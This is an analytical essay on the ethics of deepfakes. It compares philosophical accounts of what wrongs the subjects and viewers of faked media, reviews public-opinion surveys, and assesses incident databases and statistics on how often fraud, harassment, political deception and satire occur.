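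Kirkpatrick compares the wrong to forging a cheque. A owes B £50 and means to pay, but before A does, B steals A's chequebook, forges A's signature on a cheque for £50 and cashes it. B has received no more than A owed, but has taken over A's authority to make the payment. Kirkpatrick thinks that forging the cheque would wrong A even if an accident stopped B from cashing it. Likewise, the maker of the duplicate film has forged a performance, however accurate the film's content. Adding a disclaimer would not make this permissible, just as admitting to a forgery does not make the forgery permissible.

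The actor's case may also involve ordinary harm, because a duplicate that viewers cannot tell from the original may compete with it. In *The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon*, Preminger and Kugler (2024) see this kind of substitution as one of the main dangers for performers, who may lose paid work to their own replicas. An actor who earns money from the original scene could therefore object to the duplicate on any harm-based account.

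The cheque is also a doubtful comparison for pornography. A signature on a cheque has power because banks treat it as an order to pay. A face in a film is not an order to do anything, so the comparison cannot prove much until someone shows that a face works like a signature. Kirkpatrick does point out that the American right of publicity gives people authority over their likeness by letting them control commercial use of their identity. But Kirkpatrick also notes that the right's usual basis is economic, and that it does not explain what is wrong with a fake that nobody sells.

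The comparison fits fraud best. In the Arup case, the chief financial officer's image and voice functioned like a signature because they helped persuade an employee to release the money. But the company bore the loss, and the officer's authority over his likeness seems secondary.

### Oppression, domination and consent

According to Kirkpatrick, Öhman himself attributed the wrong of the never-shared film partly to pornography's place in a wider system of gender oppression, rather than to authority. Something that seems private gets its moral significance from that system. This is why a deepfake of a famous actress may seem worse than one of a male politician, even if both are made for sexual pleasure and both people would rather the film did not exist.

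Kirkpatrick answers by imagining that A is a rich, white, heterosexual Western man. Most people would presumably still think that B had wronged him, so oppression cannot be the only source of the wrong, although it may explain why such films are worse for women and what they do to women as a group. This answer is fair, but it leaves open the possibility that a fake of a woman involves two wrongs, one against her and one against women generally. The second wrong would have no counterpart in a scam call using a man's cloned voice.

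Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, also find more than one kind of injury to the subject. They call pornographic deepfakes "virtual domination" because they turn a particular woman into a digital toy that does whatever the user demands. Users of the original Reddit forum casually requested videos of named actresses performing specific sex acts. Rini and Cohen point out that neither the actresses nor the pornographic performers whose bodies appeared in the videos had agreed to this. An account that considers only the person whose face is shown can easily overlook the harm to the performer.

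Politicians and celebrities are more exposed to what Rini and Cohen call illocutionary harm, which a person suffers when somebody illegitimately forces them to say something they did not wish to say. They illustrate it with a legend about Lyndon Johnson that they think is almost certainly untrue. Johnson supposedly wanted to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs, and when an aide objected that nobody would believe it, replied that the point was to make the man deny it. A deepfake could harm a politician in the same way by forcing them to deny it publicly, even if everyone accepted the denial at once.

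An accurate deepfake can also cause illocutionary harm. It might attribute to a celebrity an opinion they hold but had kept private, and they would then have to confirm it or lie about it. This harm explains why accuracy is no excuse, without appealing to authorship. The explanation does not apply to Kirkpatrick's actor, because the actor has nothing to deny.

In *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, Benn (2025) argues that sexual images create a special requirement for consent, and bases the complaint of the person depicted on this requirement. Consent to a sexual act is not consent to a picture of it. If a couple have sex in a rented flat and the owner films them with a hidden camera, the filming is wrong even though the sex is not. Benn argues that the requirement also applies to doctored sexual images of an identifiable person.

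Benn reaches this view by ruling out two legal explanations, defamation and privacy. Defamation requires a falsehood that makes someone look depraved or ridiculous. A faked sexual image of a child does not make the child look depraved, and to think it does is to blame the victim. Privacy explains why a real photograph of a private act is wrong, but a fabricated image need not reveal anything private. Benn thinks the argument can extend to other kinds of image. Still, it starts from the idea that sex creates a special demand for consent, which gives a reason to treat synthetic intimate imagery differently from a fake product endorsement, though both use a likeness without permission.

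### Depiction and simulation

If everyone has authority over the use of their image, a good deal of harmless behaviour may be wrong. Kirkpatrick considers someone who shows a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger, a hobbyist who paints a realistic portrait of a celebrity from a public picture, an animator who draws a crude caricature that embarrasses a politician, and someone who looks at a yearbook photograph while having a sexual fantasy. None of them asks permission, but intuitively none of them wrongs the person in the picture.

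Kirkpatrick deals with the portrait, the caricature and the haircut by distinguishing depiction from simulation. A painter or cartoonist uses their own skill and labour to interpret the subject. The picture is a statement about the person and does not purport to be something the person did. A deepfake program uses data about the subject's face or voice as raw material for a new performance. People may stop others from simulating them, but not from interpreting them. The sexual fantasy is permissible instead because it stays in the head, whereas even a private deepfake is an object outside its maker's mind.

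The distinction works well for the haircut and the crude caricature, but it is much less convincing when the results look alike. Suppose a skilled painter makes a photorealistic nude of a classmate and passes copies round the school. Under Kirkpatrick's test, the painting is depiction and leaves the classmate's authority intact, while a nearly identical picture from an image generator would violate it. The classmate is unlikely to see the difference. Kirkpatrick does extend the authority account to genuine intimate images shared without consent, because sharing them denies people the right to decide how far others may see them exposed. That might cover the painting too, but then the classmate is protected by a right over sexual exposure, which doesn't depend on whether an algorithm made the image.

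Satire creates the opposite problem for the view that deepfakes are wrong because they are unauthorised simulations. On this view, a cartoon of the Pope in a puffer jacket is permissible because it is a depiction, but the AI picture of 2023 is a simulation, so its maker wronged him. A watermark wouldn't change that, and neither would viewers knowing the picture was fake. A defender of the view could reply that the wrong was minor and the joke outweighed it. But the defender would then have to give up the idea that unauthorised simulation explains why bad deepfakes are bad, because this picture is also an unauthorised simulation and few people would call it bad at all.

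Preminger and Kugler draw a similar distinction based on the result. The law has long allowed actors and impersonators to portray real people without a licence, but they think deepfakes deserve different treatment because they are so realistic. Even if Taylor Swift has publicly opposed automatic weapons, a deepfake can show her selling them, which "hijacks" her record of behaviour. This explains why a video is worse than a clumsy video-game avatar. On this account, the injury also depends partly on viewers, because other people rely on that record, and a fake that no one could mistake for part of it would not cause this injury.

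### Where the single wrong runs out

Even if unauthorised use of a likeness is always wrong, it may not be what is wrong with every objectionable deepfake. *Position* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026) reports that fraudsters have used Elon Musk's likeness to advertise an investment scam, with losses in the billions of dollars. Musk may well object, but the investors have the most serious complaint, and nobody has used their faces or voices.

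The investors' complaint depends little on Musk's. If the deepfake had shown an invented, AI-generated financier instead, there would be no subject to wrong, but the investors would have lost the same money through the same deception. If a real celebrity had permitted the fake and taken a share of the proceeds, the celebrity's authority would be intact, but the investors would be worse off because one more person had conspired against them. Kirkpatrick's own comparison supports the same conclusion. If B had bought a bicycle with a cheque forged in A's name and the bank had refused to pay, the shopkeeper would have had his own complaint, which would not have been about A's authority over A's signature.

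A fake picture of an explosion can cause a panic even though it contains no one's likeness. A false written report can do the same, which suggests that the picture is objectionable simply because it deceives people about something important.

A minister might approve a fake video of himself wading through a flooded town he never visited. Because he authorised it, he is the author of the performance in every sense that Kirkpatrick requires. The video wrongs the voters who admire his courage, not the minister.

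Lack of consent is common to all these cases, but it is too general to put deepfakes in a category of their own. The student did not agree to the nude, and neither the investor nor the voters agreed to be deceived. People who are burgled or sold a faulty car did not consent either. A wrong broad enough to cover every bad deepfake also covers most other wrongs. Deception, the other obvious candidate for a single wrong, is more specific, but it leaves out the fake nude that everyone knows is fake.

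### Harm to the subject and harm to viewers

The alternative is to accept at least two wrongs, one to viewers and one to the person depicted. Qiwei and colleagues, information scientists at the University of Michigan, argue that the harm to that person is an injury to dignity, which they treat as a human right.

Qiwei and colleagues describe two forms of it. In one, an AI model retains someone's recognisable likeness without their consent. In the other, someone deliberately keeps the likeness but changes the picture, for example by removing the person's clothes. The first is close to Kirkpatrick's idea that the wrong can begin before anyone sees anything, though Qiwei and colleagues are more interested in what engineers should defend against than in whether harmless wrongs exist.

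Their best argument for keeping the two apart is that truth and consent vary independently. A synthetic nude can be harmless if the person shown made it as a form of self-expression, while a former partner can do harm by sharing a genuine one, so knowing whether a picture is authentic does not settle whether it wrongs anyone. The interests of viewers and subjects sometimes conflict. A woman whose real intimate photographs are circulating may be better off if people suspect they are fake, and a tool that proves them genuine removes that protection.

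Some deepfakes, such as recordings doctored to ruin someone, harm both the person depicted and the people deceived. Rini and Cohen describe a similar case that did not need AI. In 2016 Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, the governor of Jakarta, known as Ahok, criticised his opponents' partisan use of religion in a speech. A video edited to leave out one word made him seem to be criticising the Koran itself. After an enormous public outcry, he lost his post and went to prison for blasphemy. On a smaller scale, a faked recording of a school principal ranting about pupils could mislead parents and end the principal's career.

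Ahok's case fits the division between subject and viewer awkwardly. Most of the damage fell on the subject, as with a fake nude. But it happened because viewers believed something false, as with a scam. Had everyone known about the missing word, there would have been no outrage and probably no conviction, whereas a fake nude can go on hurting its subject after everyone knows what it is. Who suffers and whether the suffering depends on belief are two questions, and they can be answered separately:

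| | Depends on viewers believing the fake | Does not depend on belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Falls on the subject** | Ahok loses his post over words he did not say | Classmates share a nude that they know is fake |
| **Falls on viewers** | Investors pay into a scheme that Musk never endorsed | Voters judge a politician by a video they know is fake (arguably) |

An experiment suggests that the last cell is not empty, odd as it is to say that a fake has harmed viewers who saw through it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* describes how researchers in two countries showed people altered videos in which two public figures contradicted everything they were known to stand for. Most of the audience recognised the deception, yet the figures' reputations still suffered. The chief victims were the people in the videos, but if voters judge a politician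 by something they know never happened, someone has distorted their judgement without giving them a false belief.

So the distinction between subject and viewer is useful but somewhat rough, and it leaves people out. Rothman adds a third group, people close to the subject or financially tied to them, such as a parent who sees their child in a pornographic deepfake or a record company that has invested in a singer. And if Öhman is right about gender oppression, pornographic deepfakes also harm women who don't appear in them.

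### Sorting by permission and deception

Lawyers and legislators usually sort deepfakes by context, with separate rules for elections, pornography and entertainment. Rothman thinks this has discouraged people from asking whether the deepfakes in these contexts really differ. Her own two questions, about permission and deception, yield four categories for deepfakes of humans:

- Unauthorised deepfakes use a real person's likeness without permission. A fake advertisement in which Tom Hanks promotes a dental plan is one, and so is a classmate's fake nude.
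- Authorised deepfakes have the subject's permission, like the younger versions of Hanks and Robin Wright in the 2024 film *Here*.
- Deceptively authorised deepfakes have permission in a legal sense, but the subject never knowingly approved the particular use.
- Fictional deepfakes show people who do not exist, like the AI-generated actor Tilly Norwood.

Deception then matters within each category. A fictional deepfake has no subject to injure, but Rothman would still regulate one that was likely to pass for a real person. An authorised deepfake can mislead the public as badly as an unauthorised one, so Rothman would also regulate the one of the minister in the flooded town. Rothman would allow some unauthorised deepfakes, particularly political commentary and creative retellings of history that do not fool anybody. This leaves room for satirical deepfakes, whereas Kirkpatrick would allow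 satire only in other forms, such as drawings.

The category of deceptive authorisation corrects a weakness in any account that relies on permission. In one lawsuit that Rothman discusses, two voice actors allege that the software company Lovo paid them for recordings, which it said were for "research purposes only", and then offered clones of their voices to its customers. People also agree to website terms they seldom read, which claim broad rights to alter their pictures. Rothman thinks these people have the same complaint as if nobody had asked them, whereas they would have none if a signature or a click settled whether a use is authorised. This resembles Benn's point that consent to an act does not extend to a picture of it. It also makes permission a matter of degree, which depends on how well the subject understood the use and how closely the use matches what they agreed to.

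The scheme neither supports a single category of deepfake harm nor keeps the four familiar families. It classes a fake nude and a fake cookware advertisement together as unauthorised, but puts two romance scams in different groups if one uses a stolen face and the other an invented one.

The least attractive part of this view is that it groups a fake nude with a fake cookware advertisement. Rothman acknowledges that unauthorised deepfakes are especially degrading when they place someone in pornography, even if nobody is fooled. But this reintroduces context as a measure of how serious the wrong is. A legislature that based penalties only on permission and deception would have no reason to punish a labelled fake nude more severely than a labelled fake advertisement.

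### What the public thinks

Surveys can help check Öhman's claim about what "most people" feel. The most relevant evidence comes from three American studies in *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021). In the main one, a representative sample of American adults judged nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for the makers. Labelling the videos as fictional did not make them seem less wrong.

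By contrast, participants thought non-pornographic deepfakes were substantially less wrong if they carried a label, and also less wrong if the subject was not doing something inherently defamatory, such as taking illegal drugs. In a follow-up study, people wanted both civil and criminal liability for creating deepfakes. In another, they judged making and spreading a pornographic deepfake to be as harmful as spreading a genuine intimate image without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

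Someone who believed in two wrongs would predict roughly this result. Viewers can learn from a label that the events are not real, so a label should reduce the wrong of deceiving them but not the wrong done to the subject of a sexual image. Kirkpatrick could accommodate the result by saying that a label removes some of the harm from a non-sexual deepfake, while the underlying violation of authority remains. But if that violation were the main thing wrong with such videos, neither a label nor the presence of drugs should have made so large a difference, since the maker uses the likeness without permission in every case.

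The comparison with genuine images may matter even more for whether deepfake harms form one category, because these people judged pornographic deepfakes to be more like real photographs leaked by an ex-partner than like other deepfakes. Kugler and Pace therefore argue that American courts should treat laws against pornographic deepfakes like laws against genuine nonconsensual images. They think the law can probably treat other deepfakes only as defamation, though perhaps with heavier penalties than for a defamatory written story.

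Later studies have mostly addressed other questions, so they do not test the result about labels again. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, examined the effect of the victim's gender and race in a preregistered experiment with 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Earlier research, described in PsyPost's *New research links deepfake to psychopathic tendencies*, found that people saw pornographic deepfakes of women as more harmful and more criminal than those of men. Men judged the cases less severely when the victim was a celebrity, while women made no such distinction. The researchers replicated these findings with 364 people in the UK.

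Few moral theories would say that being famous gives a woman a weaker claim over sexual images of herself, so the men's answers are better evidence of a prejudice about celebrities than of a moral fact. Attitude surveys can show that philosophers have misjudged what people think, but they cannot settle what is wrong, because people's moral views can be mistaken.

Survey answers about deepfakes can be hard to reconcile with one another. In a British survey by the consultancy Crest Advisory, 92% of respondents agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, yet most thought that other crimes, such as the theft of a phone, are more harmful. According to the journalist Graham Turner, one in four of the 1,700 respondents saw nothing wrong with creating and sharing sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent, or felt neutral about it. Together, these figures imply that at least one respondent in six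 called sexual deepfakes harmful but did not call creating and sharing them without consent wrong. Some of these respondents may distinguish harm from wrong, but it is more likely that people answer such questions quickly and do not compare their answers.

Support for a policy also may not show why people think deepfakes are wrong. In an American survey described in Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds*, 81% agreed that platforms should have to remove unauthorised deepfakes as they would remove copyrighted music. The question mentioned neither sex nor deception, so the answer looks like support for a general claim over one's likeness. But 84% of the same respondents also wanted labels and watermarks on AI-generated content, and people can support removal without considering satire or believing that every unauthorised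 fake wrongs its subject.

The experiment on political reputations is also a reason for caution about Kugler and Pace's result. Their participants thought a label made non-sexual deepfakes much less wrong, perhaps because they assumed that a fake does little damage once people know it is fake. If a politician's reputation can suffer even when viewers are not fooled, that assumption is partly mistaken, and better-informed participants might have judged the labelled videos more harshly.

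A fair test of Öhman's case would also have to describe a film that can never leak, and check whether respondents accepted this. Those who didn't would be judging an ordinary private deepfake, which someone might find.

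## How often each kind of harm occurs

Nobody has counted how often each kind of deepfake harm occurs, which anyone dividing a prevention budget among them would want to know. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described AI-made scams, blackmail and nonconsensual intimate imagery as well documented, but found that systematic data on their prevalence and severity "remains limited". Many partial counts exist, covering news events, online videos, complaints to the police, dollars lost and survey answers. They rank the four families differently, largely because they measure different things.

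### How incident databases work

An incident database catalogues reported cases of harm, which editors or software collect mostly from news coverage. According to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, such databases rely mainly on irregular donations, volunteers who enter the data, and reports from the public. Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article, a court filing, or another public document. Its editors decide whether the document describes a new incident, one already recorded, or none.

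*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a meaningful part. An editor must be able to say what happened, to whom and in what setting, and that the harm probably would not have occurred in much the same way without AI. An attempt can count as a near harm, for example when a bank employee stops someone who is about to transfer money to a voice-clone scammer. The editors record public allegations without trying to establish whether each one is true, which is why many of their titles contain "reportedly" or "purportedly".

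The harmed party in a record can be a person, an institution, or an interest such as "epistemic integrity", which is roughly people's ability to know what is true. Editors can therefore record a fake political video without evidence that it changed a vote, just as they can record a scam advertisement before anyone finds an investor who lost money.

In the AI Incident Database, ten articles about one event count as ten reports but one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the total as over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports. By the end of July 2026, the database's incident numbers had reached 1,618.

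Incidents vary widely in size. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for November 2025 to January 2026 lists one record for sexual images of at least 400 minors at a school in Zacatecas, Mexico, and one for advertisements that reportedly cost 5,000 Swedish investors 500 million kronor. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for May to July lists one record for a single $13,000 extortion call in a daughter's cloned voice. It also has one record for fake airport videos of voters supporting the Kosovo politician Albin Kurti and another for fake airport videos of voters opposing him. The editors may also create a record for a campaign and further records for events within it. The number of incidents therefore doesn't measure the number of victims or fakes.

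Other groups classify the harms. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page describes one scheme, in which two CSET annotators code each incident independently and colleagues review their work. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a cheaper method, in which language models sort the same incidents under five taxonomies. The MIT team has begun comparing eight models with expert reviewers to see how reliable the results are.

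### What the databases contain

Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, groups new records by theme every three months. The table combines the May to July figures with the February to April figures from Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

| Theme | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 22 | 27 | 49 |
| Political and geopolitical influence | 16 | 25 | 41 |
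| Privacy, identity, likeness and reputation | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Synthetic sexual abuse | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| All other AI incidents | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| **All new records** | **109** | **148** | **257** |

These themes match the four families only loosely. The privacy theme includes cases of robot vacuum cleaners exposing footage from people's homes, and the political theme includes covert campaigns that used a chatbot to write text.

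The political total is also less reliable than it looks. Of the 25 political records from May to July, 14 concern Kosovo. Atherton explains that reports of fake media around an election there prompted a deliberate search back through the local press, and warns against treating such clusters as measures of frequency. Without the Kosovo records, political influence would have had 11 entries that quarter, one fewer than sexual abuse. A quarter with more records also does not mean that harm has increased, because editors keep adding old cases. For example, a record added in the winter of 2025–26 concerns deepfakes from the Delhi election of 2020.

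TechRound reports that an earlier tally by the news site Cybernews found deepfake audio, video or images in 179 of the 346 incidents it reviewed from 2025 in the database. Of the 132 fraud cases, 107 used deepfakes, so fraud accounted for about 60% of the year's recorded deepfake incidents.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor. According to OECD figures, it had about 17,000 entries in September 2026, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The gap is mainly due to method. Software assembles the OECD's entries from news articles, and the total includes hazards (events that could have led to harm) as well as incidents. The monitor covers every kind of AI, so its total is not a count of deepfakes.

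Software also writes the reason for each entry's label. OECD's *Cybercriminals Weaponize AI for Global Phishing and Deepfake Scams* (2026) treats scams against individuals, companies and governments, with losses in the billions of dollars, as one incident. That entry would probably not meet the AI Incident Database's requirement of a specific event. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026) likewise groups several campaign advertisements together, and lists eroded voter trust as the harm. A monitor like this is useful for finding cases, but its total depends heavily on how much journalists write about AI.

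The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, created by researchers at Purdue University, has a narrower purpose. It collects politically significant images and videos, including "cheapfakes" edited without AI, and the researchers code them with categories from political science and misinformation research. This makes it useful for comparing political fakes with each other. But because it contains only political material, it can't be used to estimate how common political fakes are among deepfakes as a whole.

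### Two studies of recorded incidents

Trifonova and Venkatagiri (2024), in *Misinformation, Fraud, And Stereotyping*, examined 50 varied incidents of deepfake harm. They thought researchers had neglected harms to individuals from deepfakes other than nonconsensual intimate imagery. The most common types of harm were relational, systemic, financial and emotional. Apart from intimate imagery, the main harmful uses were misinformation and disinformation, fraud, and the misrepresentation or stereotyping of marginalised groups, such as women and racial minorities.

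That last use fits none of the four families well. A fake picture of an invented member of a minority group behaving badly need not deceive anyone about an election, take anyone's money or show a real person. Trifonova and Venkatagiri call their analysis preliminary. Because its 50 incidents were chosen for variety, they are a reasonable basis for listing harms but a poor one for estimating how common each is.

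Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, worked on a larger scale. They took every incident involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository called AIAAIC, 499 in all. They left out the OECD's monitor because it is automatic and defines incidents more broadly. For each incident, two researchers recorded four things:

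- the type of output, such as text, image, audio or video
- up to two groups of people or organisations that suffered harm
- up to two harms, from a list of 41 in 12 categories
- every failure that contributed, from a list of 14 that included false statements by a model, poor training data and malicious use.

The two coders practised together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement by discussion. If a report left it unclear whether harm had occurred, they assumed it had. For example, a chatbot had persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and they coded the incident as though the decision had been a mistake. This rule keeps the coding consistent, but the totals may include harms that never happened.

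Malicious use was the most common failure, contributing to 198 incidents (40%). The next most common, problematic collection and use of data, contributed to 86. Malicious use was also the leading failure for every type of output except text. Most incidents harmed somebody who had not been using the AI system, whereas an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found the reverse. Fake nudes, scams and political fakes all fit the pattern of harm to non-users, since neither the subject nor the viewer is usually the person operating the software.

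The coding is less helpful for counting the families separately. Pornographic fakes appeared mostly under psychological harm, scams and extortion under financial harm, and false stories about politicians under political and economic harm. But the largest category, harm to autonomy, included both companies that had paid fake executives and people defamed with fake offensive remarks, because both involved impersonation. Each incident could be coded under two harms, so the same fraud might also appear under financial harm, and the number of frauds can't be worked out from the category totals.

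### Complaints, videos and survey answers

The FBI counts complaints from people who think they are victims of online crime. Its report for 2025 was the first to give a separate figure for AI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million. Losses across all 1,008,597 complaints were $20.877 billion, so those mentioning AI made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

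The average loss for complaints that mention AI is about twice the overall average, but the overall figure includes many online crimes with little or no direct loss. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports about 453,000 complaints of online fraud, with losses of $17.7 billion. That is roughly $39,000 per complaint, only slightly less than the $40,000 average for complaints that mention AI.

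Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low. The figures also cover more than deepfakes, since scammers use AI for fake social media profiles and identity documents as well as for voice clones and videos, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). A complaint mentions AI only if the victim suspects it. Victims of a very good voice clone may never realize it was one, while others may mistake a skilled human mimic for AI.

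The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed, counts images and videos. According to *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026), its analysts assessed 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, roughly a 260-fold rise. A change that large is unlikely to be an artefact of how the analysts searched, though the ratio is so high partly because the 2024 count was so low.

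The charity's figures exclude adults, and they are weighted towards the open web, so they miss much of what circulates in encrypted chats. They also count videos rather than victims, and one child may appear in many videos. A video may also show a child who does not exist. Such a video is still abuse material, but it is not synthetic intimate imagery of an identifiable person.

Counts of child victims are harder to find and can conflict. Raza writes that deepfakes in South Korean schools had thousands of victims in 2024. But the headline of a news report Raza cites gives the education ministry's count for that year as 799 students and 31 teachers. The higher number may well be closer to the truth, because the ministry could count only the cases it heard about.

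Surveys can reach people who never complained to anyone. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a YouGov survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, conducted in May and June 2023. Overall, 2.2% said they had been a victim of deepfake pornography since turning 18 (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 2.6%). Specifically, 1.2% said someone had made such material of them, 1.3% that someone had posted or sent it, and 1.2% that someone had threatened to. The highest national rates were 3.7% in Australia and 3.1% in South Korea. Across the whole sample, 1.8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share deepfake pornography.

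Unexpectedly, about 1.6% of men said that someone had made a pornographic deepfake of them, compared with 0.7% of women, and men were also about twice as likely to report threats. The gap for actual sharing was smaller and not statistically significant. Blackmailers may target men more often than news coverage suggests, but the result could also be partly an error. When the true rate is only 1% or 2%, a few people who misread the question or answer as a joke can change the measured rate a great deal.

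Other features of the survey probably make its figure too low for today. Umbach and colleagues asked only about deepfake videos, so victims of fake still photographs would not count. Some victims do not know a fake of them exists. The survey is also more than three years old and left out everyone under 18.

### The 96% and 98% figures

Journalists and campaigners often write that 96% or 98% of deepfakes are pornographic. The 96% figure comes from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold software for detecting deepfakes. In 2019 it found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as nonconsensual pornography. It found the pornographic videos largely on websites devoted to deepfake pornography, while the non-pornographic videos it studied came from YouTube. The 98% figure comes from Home Security Heroes, an American consumer website about online security, which said in 2023 that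 it had analysed 95,820 deepfake videos.

Both percentages are based only on published videos that a researcher could find. They exclude phone calls with cloned voices, fake video calls (which leave nothing on a public website), and fake nude photographs passed around a school. A pornography site that uploads a thousand clips of the same actress adds a thousand to the total, and the clips may stay there for years, whereas a platform may delete a scam advertisement within days.

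The figures are therefore good evidence that the people who made and published deepfake videos in those years overwhelmingly made pornography, but not that 96% of deepfake harm is sexual or that 96% of victims are victims of pornography. They are also compatible with Cybernews's finding that most deepfake incidents in 2025 were frauds, because they are counts of videos on websites, while Cybernews counted events in the news. What people make may have changed since 2023, now that ordinary users can generate a realistic video from a sentence.

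### Ranking the four families

The effect of the unit shows most clearly when the same families of harm are counted by incidents, by victims and by money. The incidents are the AI Incident Database's new records from February to July 2026, with sexual abuse used as a proxy for harassment. The victims are respondents to the ten-country survey and complainants to the FBI, and the money is the FBI's total.

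| Family | Incidents | Victims | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 49 (first) | 22,364 complaints in the US in 2025 (second) | $893 million (first) |
| Political deception | 41 (second) | Depends on who counts as a victim | No total |
| Harassment | 23 (third) | 2.2% of adults in ten countries (first) | No total |
| Satire | Seldom recorded | No count | No total |

Fraud ranks first by number of incidents and harassment third, but harassment ranks first by number of victims. The ten countries have about 560 million adults, so 2.2% would be about 12 million people, compared with some 22,000 American complaints about fraud. Fraud also ranks first by money lost, and the other three kinds of harm cannot really be ranked on that measure. Political fakes can cause financial losses too. Li and colleagues mention the AI picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that caused a dip in the US stock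 market in 2023, but investors who sell shares in a panic do not usually report their losses to the FBI.

The comparison of victims is rougher than it looks in the table. The survey covers the whole adult life of everyone in the sample, whereas the FBI's figure covers only people in one country who came forward in one year. If only one in 20 victims of AI fraud complained, and there were as many victims in each of the past six years, there would be about 2.7 million American victims, or 1% of adults, and harassment would still be more common. If only one in 50 complained, the share would be 2.5% and fraud would be slightly more common. Nobody knows the true reporting rate, so the table's order is likely but not certain.

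Political deception could rank almost anywhere by number of victims. If only the politicians in the fakes count as victims, there are very few. If every voter misled by a fake counts, one successful clip could have more victims than all the scams in the FBI's report. Anyone counting victims therefore has to decide first how to apply the earlier distinction between harm to the subject and harm to viewers.

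### Which cases the counts miss

Raza considers the AI Incident Database useful for checking particular cases but not for measuring volume, because its contents depend on curation. Much of that curation happens before an editor sees anything, through what the press covers. News outlets in many countries will report a fake of a president, but a fake of a student may not even reach the local paper. Li and colleagues suspect that the press over-reports deepfake impersonations because they are sensational and easy to understand. Scams that imitate famous people get more coverage for the same reason, so the roundups include many fake Elon Musks. A scam call that imitates a grandson's voice to his grandmother is less likely to be noticed.

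Shame probably hides more cases of harassment than of any other harm. A person who reports a fake nude has to show or describe it to a stranger, and publicity can lead more people to look for it. Shame may be especially likely to keep men from reporting. In the survey, men reported at least as much victimisation as women, yet only one of the sexual cases that Atherton describes from February to April clearly involves a male victim, a man in Kansas whom someone tried to extort with fake nudes. Fraud victims can be ashamed too, but they have a reason to come forward because a bank or the police may be able to recover the money.

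Before the FBI counted AI-enabled fraud separately, it recorded many voice-clone frauds as "business email compromise", its name for scams in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. The Arup case would fit that category well. AI fraud therefore appears suddenly in the 2025 statistics partly because the FBI changed how it classifies fraud.

How often a harm appears in a sample depends as much on the rules for including cases as on the supply of reports. Veitch, Shem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms*, collected 257 privacy incidents from six American, British and Australian news outlets. They normally required an article to state that someone had been harmed, but waived this for nonconsensual explicit imagery because it is well established that such imagery is harmful. They excluded disinformation altogether. Both choices are sensible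 in a study of privacy, but a comparison of deepfake harms based on this sample would include many sexual cases and no political ones.

Satire is the hardest family to count because, as Atherton writes, the AI Incident Database "does not generally catalogue political satire involving AI". The exceptions tend to be items that came from an official source or drew objections. The database includes the White House's apparently altered photograph of a crying protester and a viral AI video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, which drew complaints from Hollywood. Jokes that bother nobody are not recorded, so the database cannot show how many harmless fakes there are for each harmful one.

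## Whether the harms have common causes

The Arup fraud had several causes. Software imitated the chief financial officer, the criminals wanted money, employees tend to do what a finance chief tells them, and the payments went through before anyone stopped them. Someone who asks whether deepfake harms share a cause could have any of these in mind, so it helps to separate five senses of the word:

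- The tool is the software that makes the fake.
- The motive is what the maker hopes to get from it.
- The relation is how the perpetrator knows the victim, if at all.
- The channel is the route by which the fake reaches viewers.
- The social condition is the belief, custom or institution that gives the fake its effect.

Some of the causes are social conditions, which are easy to overlook because they are older than the software. Much of the damage from a fake nude comes from people treating a sexual picture of a girl as her disgrace. A scammer with a cloned voice can get money from a grandmother because families help relatives in trouble and payments clear quickly.

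| | Harassment | Fraud | Political deception | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Image generators and editors | Voice clones, face swaps, AI pictures | Image, video and voice generators | Image, video and voice generators |
| Motive | Sexual interest, humiliation, status, sometimes money | Money | Influence over opinions or votes | Amusement, criticism |
| Relation | Often a classmate, partner or acquaintance | Usually a stranger posing as someone trusted | Usually a stranger to the voters | Usually a stranger to the subject |
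| Channel | Closed chats, forums, social media | Calls, messages, advertisements | Social media, sometimes calls | Social media |
| Social condition | Shame about sexual images, especially of women | Trust in familiar voices and in authority | Partisan distrust, little time to check | An audience that gets the joke |

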